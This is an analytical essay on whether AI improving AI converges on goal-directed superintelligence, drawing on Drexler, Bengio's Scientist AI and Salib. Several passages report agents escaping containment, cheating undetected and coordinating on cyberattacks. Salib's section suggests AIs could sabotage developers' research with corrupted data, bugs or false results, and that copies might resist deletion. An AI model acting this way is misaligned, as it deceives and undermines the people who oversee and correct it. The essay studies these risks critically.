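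Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, seems to add a good deal of ability, as Gwern predicted. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later o3. The two were about equally good at prediction after pretraining, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group, also found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more use of reinforcement learning, though it could have other causes. Pretraining was also essential, since o3 would have been useless without it.

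### Developers who have held back

If competition made the outcome inevitable, we would expect companies to press on whatever the danger. In 2026 they sometimes didn't.

OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its closed training environment. The company said it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI argues that developers need shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

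Anthropic has slowed down in a more planned way. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help improve future ones, which directly lengthens every round of the loop. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors don't always punish restraint, though 14 days may have been too little to worry them.

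Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei as proposing to slow to 50, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14 days. He thinks the only safe choice is to stop the car.

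Governments can hold companies back too. Fortune (2026) reports that US export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks. The administration had few clear rules for AI at the time, which suggests that governments have the power to act even when they don't use it.

All these cases count against the idea that companies can't stop, but they were pauses and delays, and the companies intended to continue. Amodei states that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and that progress will still seem fast. The measures are meant to give developers time to make agents safe before building stronger ones, and none of them involves giving up building agents. So the evidence is more relevant to when goal-directed superintelligence might arrive than to whether it will.

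Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully people train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they are willing or required to hold a model back, so it is not fixed. Karpf agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. But he doubts that the head of the company winning the race should decide how fast the race goes.

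### A limit on how capable AI may be

A longer-lasting form of restraint would be an agreement among developers to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed one on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

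The measure they suggested is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed shortly before. It describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Suppose a text has N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i. Then

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ  and  perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid developers from going below a certain perplexity.

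Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so limiting it would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, as Lorica notes in summarizing the reply, even though that method has its own alignment problems.

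Prediction is the more tool-like part of training, while reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results. If a limit on capability left companies able to improve only reinforcement learning, they would put their effort into the method that the theory of learned optimizers gives most reason to worry about. The limit could then slow the search for better AI and also steer it towards agents.

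*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes how a company might get around a limit on perplexity. A model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would catch this trick, but it may be unclear whether subtler changes to the training data or method count as cheating.

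They also think current pretrained models may already be good enough that reinforcement learning and similar methods could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could most likely build even smarter AI despite a cap on perplexity. If so, the cap alone would come too late to stop the loop. They still support the proposal as a first standard that developers could extend.

Constantin points out that OpenAI's post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

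### Why one company's restraint may not bind others

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a game where each does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all would prefer that everyone slow down. In such a game, learning that your rivals have slowed down gives you no reason to do the same, so an agreement to slow down would need penalties for breaking it.

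Anthropic, by contrast, says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too, in a passage quoted by Lawfare. A company that means this would rather slow down together with its rivals than race ahead of them, so it is not in a prisoner's dilemma. It lacks a way to be sure that its rivals are slowing down, and reliable inspection might be enough to get companies like this to do the same. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company means it, because one that planned to cheat would say the same thing.

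By late July 2026, about 1,290 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, according to Notebookcheck. The signers included Amodei and Pachocki. They asked for a way to verify that any slowdown is real and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

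Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its employees. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these figures would shift if companies coordinated on the pace of AI development. If rivals published them too, the figures could provide a rough check on whether an agreement was working.

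Competition law hinders agreements between competitors to hold back a product, because such agreements may look like cartels. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperation is clearly beneficial. This problem is most acute for a joint pause. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government help, and OpenAI said in June that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Governments could remove the antitrust obstacle by changing the law.

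Coordinating with China would be harder. According to Axios, US companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to Chinese developers. Anthropic has argued that democracies must stay ahead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei's plan includes coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible, but he acknowledges that checking their compliance would be hard. Some experts think a treaty like those on nuclear weapons could work. Its inspectors would have to find research and training runs, which may be easier to hide than missiles, although very large training runs need a lot of hardware and electricity.

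Even an agreement that everyone kept might only delay the outcome. Larsen and colleagues warn that if companies stop training stronger models but keep looking for better methods, they will accumulate unused discoveries. Someone could steal these, or a company could break the agreement and quickly return to something close to the old trend. Limiting the research too would reduce this danger, but inspectors would then have to monitor what researchers and their AI systems are working on as well as what they train.

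## The case that AI can improve AI without goal-directed systems

Developers would have much less to lose by not building AI that pursues goals of its own if they could get superintelligent abilities without it. Drexler, an engineer who first became known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that they can. He agrees with Good that AI could come to improve AI very quickly, but disagrees about what would improve it. He pictures a research industry much like today's, with AI doing more and more of the work, and sees no reason for that industry to turn into a single system with its own goals.

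### Research as a collection of services

Improving AI takes many kinds of work, such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these jobs requires a system that is good at everything. Drexler reasons that if AI can eventually speed up any human task, it can speed up each of these and the task of automating the rest. Improvements in AI could then speed up further improvements, even if every system involved did only one kind of job.

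He calls the end point comprehensive AI services. Together, the services could do any task people want, including building a new service when no existing one fits. If a hospital wanted a system to read a new type of scan, development services would build one, and neither they nor the scan reader would need to know how to design a spacecraft. Customers could also order agents, such as one to drive a truck, and the development services could build them without being agents themselves.

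Drexler gives two reasons why developers wouldn't need an AI that rewrites itself. One is that strong AI services should exist before a self-improving agent does. An AI that can redesign itself must already be very good at AI development, and its earlier versions must have been fairly good. Developers would already have put those versions to work on ordinary research.

The other reason is that self-modification is often bad engineering. A self-driving car that rewrote its own software would learn only from its own trips, and nobody could test the result before it went back on the road. Carmakers do better to pool the whole fleet's experience, train one new version on it, and test that version before sending it to every car. This argument is strongest for jobs that many copies of a system do repeatedly. A one-time job, such as opening a factory in an unfamiliar country, offers much less experience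 to pool.

### One round of improvement

Suppose a company wants its next model to perform as well as the current one at half the running cost. The work has five stages, and at each one we can ask whether the AI doing it needs a goal that persists after its task is done.

A proposing service starts the round. It receives the current design and the results of past experiments, and returns fifty changes worth trying. It may need great knowledge and imagination, but it doesn't need to care whether anyone tries its ideas. Much depends on how developers score it. If the company adopts a proposal with probability q, and the result is worth V with the proposal and V₀ without it, the expected result is

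qV + (1 − q)V₀

A service trained to maximize this quantity can raise V by finding better ideas or raise q by overselling the ideas it has. Overselling does not help a service trained to maximize V alone, because V is calculated on the assumption that the company says yes. Drexler recommends training advisers to maximize V alone, although he expects competition to reward the persuasive ones.

A training service then adjusts the numbers inside each candidate network to improve its score, and stops when its computing budget runs out. A run may last months, but it repeats one calculation and needs no further goal. This is true even of reinforcement learning, because the algorithm that assigns the rewards takes no actions in the world. The trained network, however, could be one of the learned optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues warned about.

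Testing services run the candidates on new problems and look for ways to make them fail. A lasting aim would be harmful here, because a tester that aimed to get a particular candidate chosen could distort its report. Drexler would use several testers with different training, reward some of them for finding faults, and let none of them remember earlier jobs. To get a bad candidate through, they would all have to cooperate without access to what the others had seen. This protection depends on how much the testers differ.

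Selection is the step that most plausibly needs a lasting aim. Ranking fifty candidates by accuracy and cost is simple, but somebody has to decide what counts as better, and a company that changed its mind every round would make no progress. In Drexler's design, people hold that aim. They set objectives, judge results and watch for danger, but they don't approve each experiment. This partly answers Gwern's point that human overseers slow everything down, because the loop doesn't wait for them. However, it may run many more rounds before they notice a problem.

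Finally, the company releases the winner as a fixed piece of software. Monitoring services check it for faults and pass their findings to the next round. These services may run for years, but like a smoke alarm, they can do so without having goals.

Suppose the new model is also better at proposing designs. The company makes it the new proposing service, and the next round starts from better ideas. The improver, I in Liu and colleagues' notation, has improved, so the loop is recursive even though no system has modified itself.

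This example shows that a search for better AI can run without goal-directed parts, but not that it will. Each round keeps whatever scores well, so it will keep networks with aims of their own if they score better, unless the testers know how to look for them. Drexler replies that strong optimization removes whatever doesn't serve the task, so the components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". That is plausible for aims that waste a lot of computing time, but an aim that uses almost none, or that helps with the task, could survive.

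### Intelligence as a resource

Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* restates the position for an era of widespread language models. He describes intelligence as a resource that people apply to tasks. The word "intelligent" can refer to the ability to learn, as when we apply it to children, or the ability to do things, as when we apply it to adults. People have both abilities together, but developers separate them by training a model, freezing it and then deploying copies, which can do a job extremely well without being changed by it.

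Drexler also thinks that evolved animals are a misleading guide to AI. Every intelligent animal descends from ancestors that kept themselves alive, so the drive to survive shaped everything else about it. Developers select models for how well they do tasks, and the training objective doesn't include the model's own survival. A model can reason about goals and act on them, but he considers this a learned skill that particular situations prompt, which doesn't require the model to want those goals itself.

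Hendrycks's argument about natural selection counts against this view, because models that companies keep and copy will spread even if no one trained them to survive. Drexler partly anticipated this in 2019, when he wrote that AI systems best avoid being scrapped by providing valuable services. His point holds as long as people can tell which systems are valuable.

Drexler writes that analyses of instrumental convergence are "often correct given their conditions", meaning they hold for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals. He thinks those conditions come from how people design systems and set tasks, whereas MIRI and Yudkowsky think they come with high ability. In his view, an AI with a deadline and a budget has little use for extra resources, because using fewer resources is part of doing the job well.

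But a limited goal doesn't always limit the means. Drexler recalls a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that a program meant only to play the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. A time limit and a budget rule that out if they hold. Even within those limits, an agent that has to pass a test by Friday may find that stealing the answers is the easiest way to do it.

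### Whether many services add up to one optimizer

A pool of AI services might act as one optimizer even though no single service does. Similarly, in a large company, one employee may only want to close the month's accounts and another to meet a sales target, but the company still pursues profit for decades, lobbies against unfavorable laws and fights off takeovers. This objection is serious because the convergence argument doesn't require the final system to be a single program.

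Drexler answers that agents with different goals have no standard way to combine those goals into one, and that their rivalry can leave them all worse off than necessary. A customer can also ask one service for a plan and pay a competing service to find its flaws, but people don't deal with a single mind this way. He accepts that the pool of services as a whole would tend towards what instrumental convergence predicts. Useful services attract resources, security services resist tampering, and research makes the whole more capable. He calls these tendencies tropisms, like a plant's tendency to grow towards light. The world economy already has all of them, and he thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that it has a will.

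A tropism differs from a plan. An economy can't foresee that a regulator is about to act and prepare a cover story, but companies inside it can, and some do, so the comparison is less reassuring than it first seems. A pool of services could also do great damage and be hard to redirect even if nothing in it planned to resist. Drexler acknowledges that there is no sharp line between agents and other systems, and he wants more research on when services that work together start to behave like an agent.

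In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give a different reason for doubting that AI development will end in one giant mind. They argue that big gains in intelligence have always been social. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones knew, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, kept grain accounts without understanding how they affected the wider economy. Evans et al. expect the next explosion to involve billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents, with intelligence growing the way a city does.

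They also cite evidence from inside single models. In earlier work with colleagues, they studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often reads like an argument among several people, and strengthening that pattern helped the models solve hard problems correctly. When models were rewarded only for accuracy, their reasoning also became more conversational.

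This finding fits a single optimizer just as well, since a person making a hard decision may also argue both sides before settling on one. The society that Evans and colleagues foresee is also full of agents, which copy themselves, give the copies parts of a problem and merge the results. Their argument is therefore a reason to doubt convergence on one dominant system, but only a weak reason to doubt convergence on goal-directed ones. They note that a corporation or state can act as a collective agent that no member fully controls. Their remedy is to build institutions in which AI systems check one another, as courts and branches of government do.

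### Keeping a long project on course

Services that retain no information after each task seem badly suited to a project like the one in MIRI's engineering example, where something has to keep track of the goal.

Drexler replies that organizations already solve the problem. People reached the Moon although nobody understood the whole project and no single agent controlled it. Planners offered options, managers chose among them, teams did limited jobs on limited budgets, and reviewers reported problems that led to new plans. AI could fill most of these roles, with several models drafting plans, others criticizing them, and people choosing among them. Drexler's 2019 report adds that machines may have to make fast decisions, such as launching a defensive missile, but that long-term strategy leaves people time to choose. An AI that could make an excellent strategic decision could also offer people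 excellent options.

NASA was goal-directed when it went to the Moon, but it could still be redirected. In 1970 it cancelled three planned Moon landings, largely to save money, and its staff turned to other projects. A long project needs persistence, but that persistence can come from an organization whose members will stop when someone with authority tells them to.

This works less well if the people in charge can't understand the plans. They would depend on summaries and criticism from AI, and their choice could become a formality. They might also hand the manager's job to an AI, which would need to hold the project's aim for as long as the project lasted. A bridge project ends when the bridge is built, but there is always a better AI model to build, so people would have to limit the work by dividing it into rounds with fixed budgets and deciding after each round whether to continue.

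### Scientist AI

Drexler wants to keep lasting aims out of AI by limiting its tasks, while Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to do so by changing how AI learns. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to understand the world without preferring any outcome. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. They want as much intelligence as possible with little of the other two.

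The design centres on a Predictor, which takes a statement about the world and returns the probability that it is true. It differs from a language model in what it learns from. People write to persuade, to entertain or to get their way, so a language model that imitates their writing may pick up their drives. Companies then train the model to please its users. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this effectively trains it to choose answers for their effects, which can give it goals nobody intended.

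LawZero would therefore label the training data with its sources, a step it calls contextualization. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company's dated announcement that its product is safe. The Predictor would learn as a fact that the company said so, and would estimate from all the evidence whether the product is safe. If the internet filled with claims that the Earth is flat, the Predictor would mostly learn more about the people making those claims.

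The training must also have consequence invariance, meaning it never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. Suppose an AI forecasts bank failures and its developers reward it for forecasts that come true. It might learn to publish alarming forecasts, because they can start a run that makes the bank fail. The Predictor would instead learn from a fixed set of past data. It could still answer questions about its own influence, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the published forecast were 80%, but it would get no reward for causing the failure.

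A second component generates hypotheses and arguments. These can be creative and even misleading, because the Predictor evaluates how much weight they deserve.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a limit on the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Before training, a network's parameters are random. If these random networks are grouped by accuracy, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share. The risk that a trained network is dangerous is then at most R times C, so if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, it would be no more than one in a million.

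The inequality is simple, but showing that R and C are small is hard. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because causing a disaster would take many wrong answers that all fit together, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. They argue that C is small because nothing in the training rewards harm. A critic could reply that training doesn't pick networks at random, and that a network which learns to plan might predict better. Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden planner would have to keep giving wrong answers about danger, which training penalizes. They accept that a network could hold beliefs it can't put into words, and that their methods might miss these. An earlier paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), also acknowledged that agency could arise in subtle, unexpected ways.

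A Predictor could help improve AI by estimating which designs would work before anyone paid to train them. But it would not look for new evidence. When two theories fit the data equally well, it averages their predictions, whereas a researcher would look for an experiment to distinguish them. It therefore lacks the advantage Gwern saw in systems that choose what to learn from, and people or other software would have to choose the experiments. Consequence invariance also forbids rewarding the Predictor for results in the world, while reinforcement learning seems to have made recent models considerably more capable. Scientist AI may therefore be safer but less capable than the agents it competes with.

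There is not yet enough evidence to say how large that cost would be. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the work was under way and much remained to be done. The July safety paper sets out what contextualization must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada.

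### Turning a predictor into an agent

Even a Predictor that worked perfectly would be easy to turn into an agent. Let Q(G | a) be its estimate of the probability of outcome G if someone takes action a. A short program could list the available actions, ask the Predictor about each one and carry out

a* = the action a with the highest Q(G | a)

and then repeat this until G happened. That is Omohundro's rational agent, with a utility function that gives 1 to G and 0 to everything else. The more accurate the Predictor, the more capable the agent would be.

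Bengio and colleagues write that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the Predictor as part of an agent, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that people can easily give ordinary language models goals in the same way. LawZero's researchers would restrict access to Scientist AI and use it to supervise agents. If an agent proposed to install a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate the chance of specific harms, and the surrounding software would block the patch if the chance was too high.

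Drexler also concedes that AI services would make general agents easier to build, and he expects someone to build such agents unless others actively prevent it. But he thinks people would by then have superintelligent services to help them detect and defend against dangerous designs. This depends on the services coming before the agents and on people using them for defence, and customers already want agents.

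This objection matters more to the convergence argument than the other two do. Drexler and Bengio may be right that a system can be superintelligent without pursuing goals, which would make step 3 false. But if such a system can quickly be turned into an agent, people who want superintelligent agents could still create them.

### Drexler's forecast and the agents of 2026

So far, Drexler's forecast has been more accurate about how AI research is organized than about the systems doing it. Companies train models, freeze them and run many copies. AI has taken over research tasks a few at a time, and the systems that lead some of Anthropic's work do so under human supervision. No single program has rewritten itself without its developers' involvement. Drexler adds that the best results increasingly come from several components working together, and that so-called agentic workflows mostly organize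 work on particular tasks.

Drexler was less right about specialization. In his 2019 report, he pictured different systems for different jobs, but one general model can now translate, write code, plan experiments and review the results, depending on its instructions. He has since acknowledged that language models may make general agents easier to build than he had thought. Using one model for many jobs also weakens the protection he expected from rival testers. If a company uses copies of one model to write code, check it and watch for trouble, the copies are likely to share blind spots and perhaps aims.

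The agents of 2026 have also not kept to their tasks as well as he expected. In September, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to avoid detection, and had coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, including cyberattacks. An agent that escapes containment to get a better score is ignoring limits on how to do its task, even though the task itself is limited.

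Drexler counts this kind of cheating among the real risks, but he considers it a problem for engineers and governments to solve and denies that capability makes it inevitable. The incidents show that giving an AI a bounded task is not enough to make it behave like a service. They don't prove Drexler wrong, since companies had deliberately trained these systems to act on their own. They test his claim that collusion is easy to prevent only if the agents worked among the varied, competing critics with limited memory that he recommended.

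## The case that capable AIs would decline to build stronger successors

Drexler wants to keep lasting aims out of AI, whereas Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, supposes that an AI already has them and asks whether it would build a more capable successor if it could. Most writers on AI risk assume it would, because a more capable system can achieve more of almost any goal. Salib argues that the AI should hold back until it can make the successor share its goals, because it would face the same danger people face when they build something smarter than themselves. He says the AI's "fear" can be a metaphor, since his argument needs only an AI that acts as if it had goals and reasons.

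### The successor as a rival

The usual argument that advanced AI threatens people has three premises. A very capable AI could have almost any goal, AIs with different goals would still seek resources and resist being switched off, and it is hard to give an AI the goal you intended. Salib points out that none of these premises depends on the builder being human. In his example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it. The steel AI starts taking apart the paper clip AI's hardware. When the paper clip AI tries to disable it, the steel AI destroys its creator.

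The paper clip AI could try giving its successor the same goal. This looks easier for an AI than for a person, because an AI could copy the code for its training objective. But the objective may reward each AI only for the paper clips it makes itself, in which case a successor with the same objective would compete with the original for steel. Salib expects most training objectives to work this way, because it is hard to teach a system anything by rewarding it for what others do.

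Even if the two AIs avoid this by sharing a single objective, so that each gets credit for all the paper clips, their values may still differ, because an AI may not care about the objective it was trained on. If the first AI learned to make paper clips by bending metal, it may have come to value bending metal. A successor trained on the same objective may discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would see this as wasting metal.

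Salib cites an experiment in which an AI learned to open chests with keys and earned rewards only for opening chests. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped it earn more rewards. The researchers then put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected all the keys. It had learned to value keys, which had gone along with the reward in training, like the agent in Hubinger's maze that seeks red things instead of doors. To pass on a goal like that, an AI would have to find it among billions of parameters, and Salib thought nobody knew how to do this.

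Some readers objected that an AI could modify itself instead of building a separate system. Peter Salib, posting as petersalib, replied that the modified AI might not share the original's goals either, and would then not want to change back.

### Which ability comes first

An AI would avoid this danger only if it recognized it and couldn't reliably pass on its goals. Salib therefore asks in what order AI will gain three abilities: recognizing the risk, improving AI, and aligning the improved AI with itself. He considers all six possible orders and thinks this one is by far the most likely. Recognizing the risk takes only some awareness of one's own goals and of how another system's might differ. Improving AI takes that awareness plus advanced research skill. Alignment looks hardest because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that also has the right goals.

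Human experience fits this order. Most people can understand the argument that AI might be dangerous, but few can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib found that GPT-4 could also explain the argument, including how it applies to an AI's own successors.

Salib predicts that once AI reaches roughly human ability, progress will level off for a time, "at least if the AIs have any say". That would give people a chance to solve alignment before AIs do. In other scenarios, an AI would solve alignment early and then improve itself as far as it could. Salib finds these less frightening than they look, because if alignment were that easy, people would probably solve it soon too.

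The ordering argument has a gap, because an AI that can explain a risk when asked won't necessarily act on it. GPT-4 could write a good essay on why an AI should not build its successor, but nothing suggests that this reasoning would have changed its behavior. An AI might also be very good at AI research without having any goals that a successor could threaten. Salib accepts that people could use such a system to improve AI and considers this a serious danger, but he doesn't count it as self-improvement.

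Salib published this forecast in May 2024, and progress has not levelled off since. Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's model research. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes how, as an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train the largest language model it could. The AI did so without further prompting, and when he asked for a better model, it tried all kinds of improvements. The new model was far weaker than the AI that built it and posed no threat to it, so this is weak evidence about what an AI would do if asked to build a real rival. Anthropic's use of Claude is more relevant, though people still supervise that work and decide what to build.

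On Lawfare's podcast, Salib concluded only that if AIs recognize the risk first, the danger of recursive self-improvement should be "somewhat lower" than in the standard story.

### An argument that needs goal-directed AI

Salib writes that the arguments of people who warn about AI are "too good", because they show that advanced AI also threatens the AIs that might build it. He takes most of his premises from those people, so if MIRI and Yudkowsky are wrong to expect capable AI to pursue goals, an AI has no reason to refuse to build a stronger successor, and Salib's argument fails too.

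Salib can reject only part of the convergence argument, because the AI that refuses to build a successor is already goal-directed, about as capable as a person, and aware that its goals differ from those of others. If he is completely right, the prediction of superintelligence would fail, but the search for better AI would still have found a goal-directed system before it stopped.

An AI's reluctance to build a successor would also be a strange kind of safety, because it could lead the AI to work against its developers. An AI threatened by a successor has reason to stop people from building one, especially since people tend to switch off old models when they have better ones. Salib suggests that AIs might corrupt researchers' data, put bugs in their code, damage their hardware or mislead them with false results. He presents this as a way AIs might save people from superintelligence, but an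 AI that can secretly sabotage a research laboratory is already out of its developers' control.

Yudkowsky saw the difficulty too, and allowed that his self-improving von Neumann might hesitate over "stomping his own utility function". In *Follow-ups to the Ngo/Yudkowsky conversation*, Tallinn replied that an AI taking off would have to deal with "its own version of the alignment problem". Yudkowsky seems to have thought a capable AI could solve this problem, since he went on to describe an AI that escapes onto the internet and experiments with redesigning itself.

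*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. It suggests that an AI built with today's training methods might work out how to build a much more comprehensible AI that could understand itself. That would remove the obstacle Salib relies on, but the first AI would still have to transfer its goals to the new design beforehand, which is the step it has reason to fear.

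### Proving that a successor is safe

A careful AI might ask for a mathematical proof that its successor will serve its goals. It would need a general reason to trust the successor's reasoning, because it couldn't check everything the successor will ever do. If it could predict all of that, it would already be just as capable as the successor.

Suppose the AI acts only when it can prove, using some set of logical rules T, that the action is safe. Its successor is faster but follows the same policy with the same rules. The AI would like to reason as follows: "My successor will act only if it has proved the action safe. Whatever T proves is true. So whatever my successor does will be safe." The second sentence causes the trouble. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that for any statement P,

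if T proves "if T can prove P, then P is true", then T proves P.

T can therefore prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. If T could prove this for every statement, it could prove anything, including that 1 equals 2. The AI can use T to show that some weaker set of rules is reliable, and so approve a successor that uses those rules. But that successor could approve only a successor with still weaker rules, and so on. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied it in 2013, looking for agents that could trust their successors without this loss.

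The obstacle affects only an AI that requires this kind of proof. Mathematicians trust arithmetic even though arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, and an AI could likewise trust rules that have worked well so far.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a different limit, which applies to any automatic check on updates. They treat AI systems as computer programs. A checker receives the current program p and a proposed replacement q, and must always finish with a yes or a no. No such checker can accept every real improvement and reject everything else for all possible programs.

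In the proof, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. Let p be a program that scores 0. Now build a program q that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker expects:

- if the checker says yes to q, then q outputs 0
- if the checker says no to q, then q outputs 1

If the checker approves q, then q is no better than p, and if it rejects q, then q is better than p, so the checker is wrong either way. A standard theorem guarantees that a program like q, which can refer to its own code, exists. The same argument applies to any score that depends only on what a program does and is higher for some programs than for others. An AI's score for how well a successor serves its goals could be one of these.

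The theorem assumes that the checker must work for every possible program, that programs can run for any length of time, and that a program can contain a copy of the checker. Letting the checker make random choices doesn't help if it must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every program. Hiding the checker makes q harder to find, but q still exists. The theorem does not cover a checker that consults a person, since a person isn't a program of this kind.

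For Salib's argument, it matters that the theorem rules out only a checker that both approves every real improvement and rejects every bad update. An AI that cares mainly about avoiding bad successors can refuse any update that doesn't come with a proof of improvement. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only after finding such a proof, works this way. Moser and colleagues show that a checker like this will miss infinitely many real improvements, but it could still approve a great many. A cautious AI would therefore forgo real improvements, but the theorem gives it no reason to stop improving.

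### An illustration of when to refuse

If an AI can't be certain about its successor, it has to decide how much risk to accept. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an AI cares only about how much forest it restores. Without a successor, it expects to restore 60 million hectares. With a successor that shares its goal, it expects 100 million. A successor with a different goal would use the land for something else and leave it with nothing. If p is the chance that the successor's goal differs, building it is worth

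(1 − p) × 100 + p × 0

million hectares on average. This equals 60 when p is 0.4, so the AI should refuse if it thinks the chance is above 40%.

More generally, let N be what the AI expects without a successor, A what it expects with one that shares its goals, and D what it expects with one that doesn't. It should refuse when p is greater than

p* = (A − N) / (A − D)

If the AI expected to restore 95 million hectares by itself, it should refuse to build the successor at any risk above 5%, but if it expected to restore only 10 million, it should accept risks of up to 90%.

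The threshold also depends on the assumption that D is 0. *Agents don't have to be aligned to help us* describes very hard alignment in similar terms, as a case where an agent of IQ 200 expects to achieve nothing once an agent of IQ 400 exists. But if a successor with somewhat different goals would still restore 50 million hectares, the threshold in the first case rises from 40% to 80%.

Below the threshold, building a successor is better than never building one, but waiting may be better still. Suppose p is 30%, so the expected result of building now is 70 million hectares. If a year of alignment research would lower p to 10% and the delay would reduce the result by 5%, the expected result of waiting is 0.9 × 95, or about 86 million. Salib's argument therefore supports a delay much more strongly than a permanent refusal.

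### Ways to improve without a new mind

An AI might be able to become much more capable without changing the part of itself that holds its goals. It could run on faster chips or run many copies of itself.

Salib accepts that faster hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement, but says the AI might need to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. However, AI companies buy faster chips every year and run their models on them, so the AI would not need a secret factory. Salib also suggests that very high speed could change an AI's priorities, since an emulated human brain running fast enough would struggle to deal with the slow world around it.

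Copies have the same goals as the original, but this doesn't help if those goals refer to the AI itself. An AI that wants to *personally* bend as much metal as possible gains nothing when a copy does it. Salib expects goals like this to be common, and he adds that large groups often behave in ways that none of their members want. An AI could reduce both problems by giving each copy a short job and deleting it afterwards, though the copies might object if they cared about surviving.

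How much this weakens Salib's argument depends on how much an AI can achieve by copying itself. A thousand copies of a good human-level researcher, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do ten thousand person-years of research in a year. Salib acknowledges in a footnote that millions of human-level AIs could amount to a superintelligence if people allowed them to work together freely. The copies could also work on alignment until the original was confident enough to build a new design.

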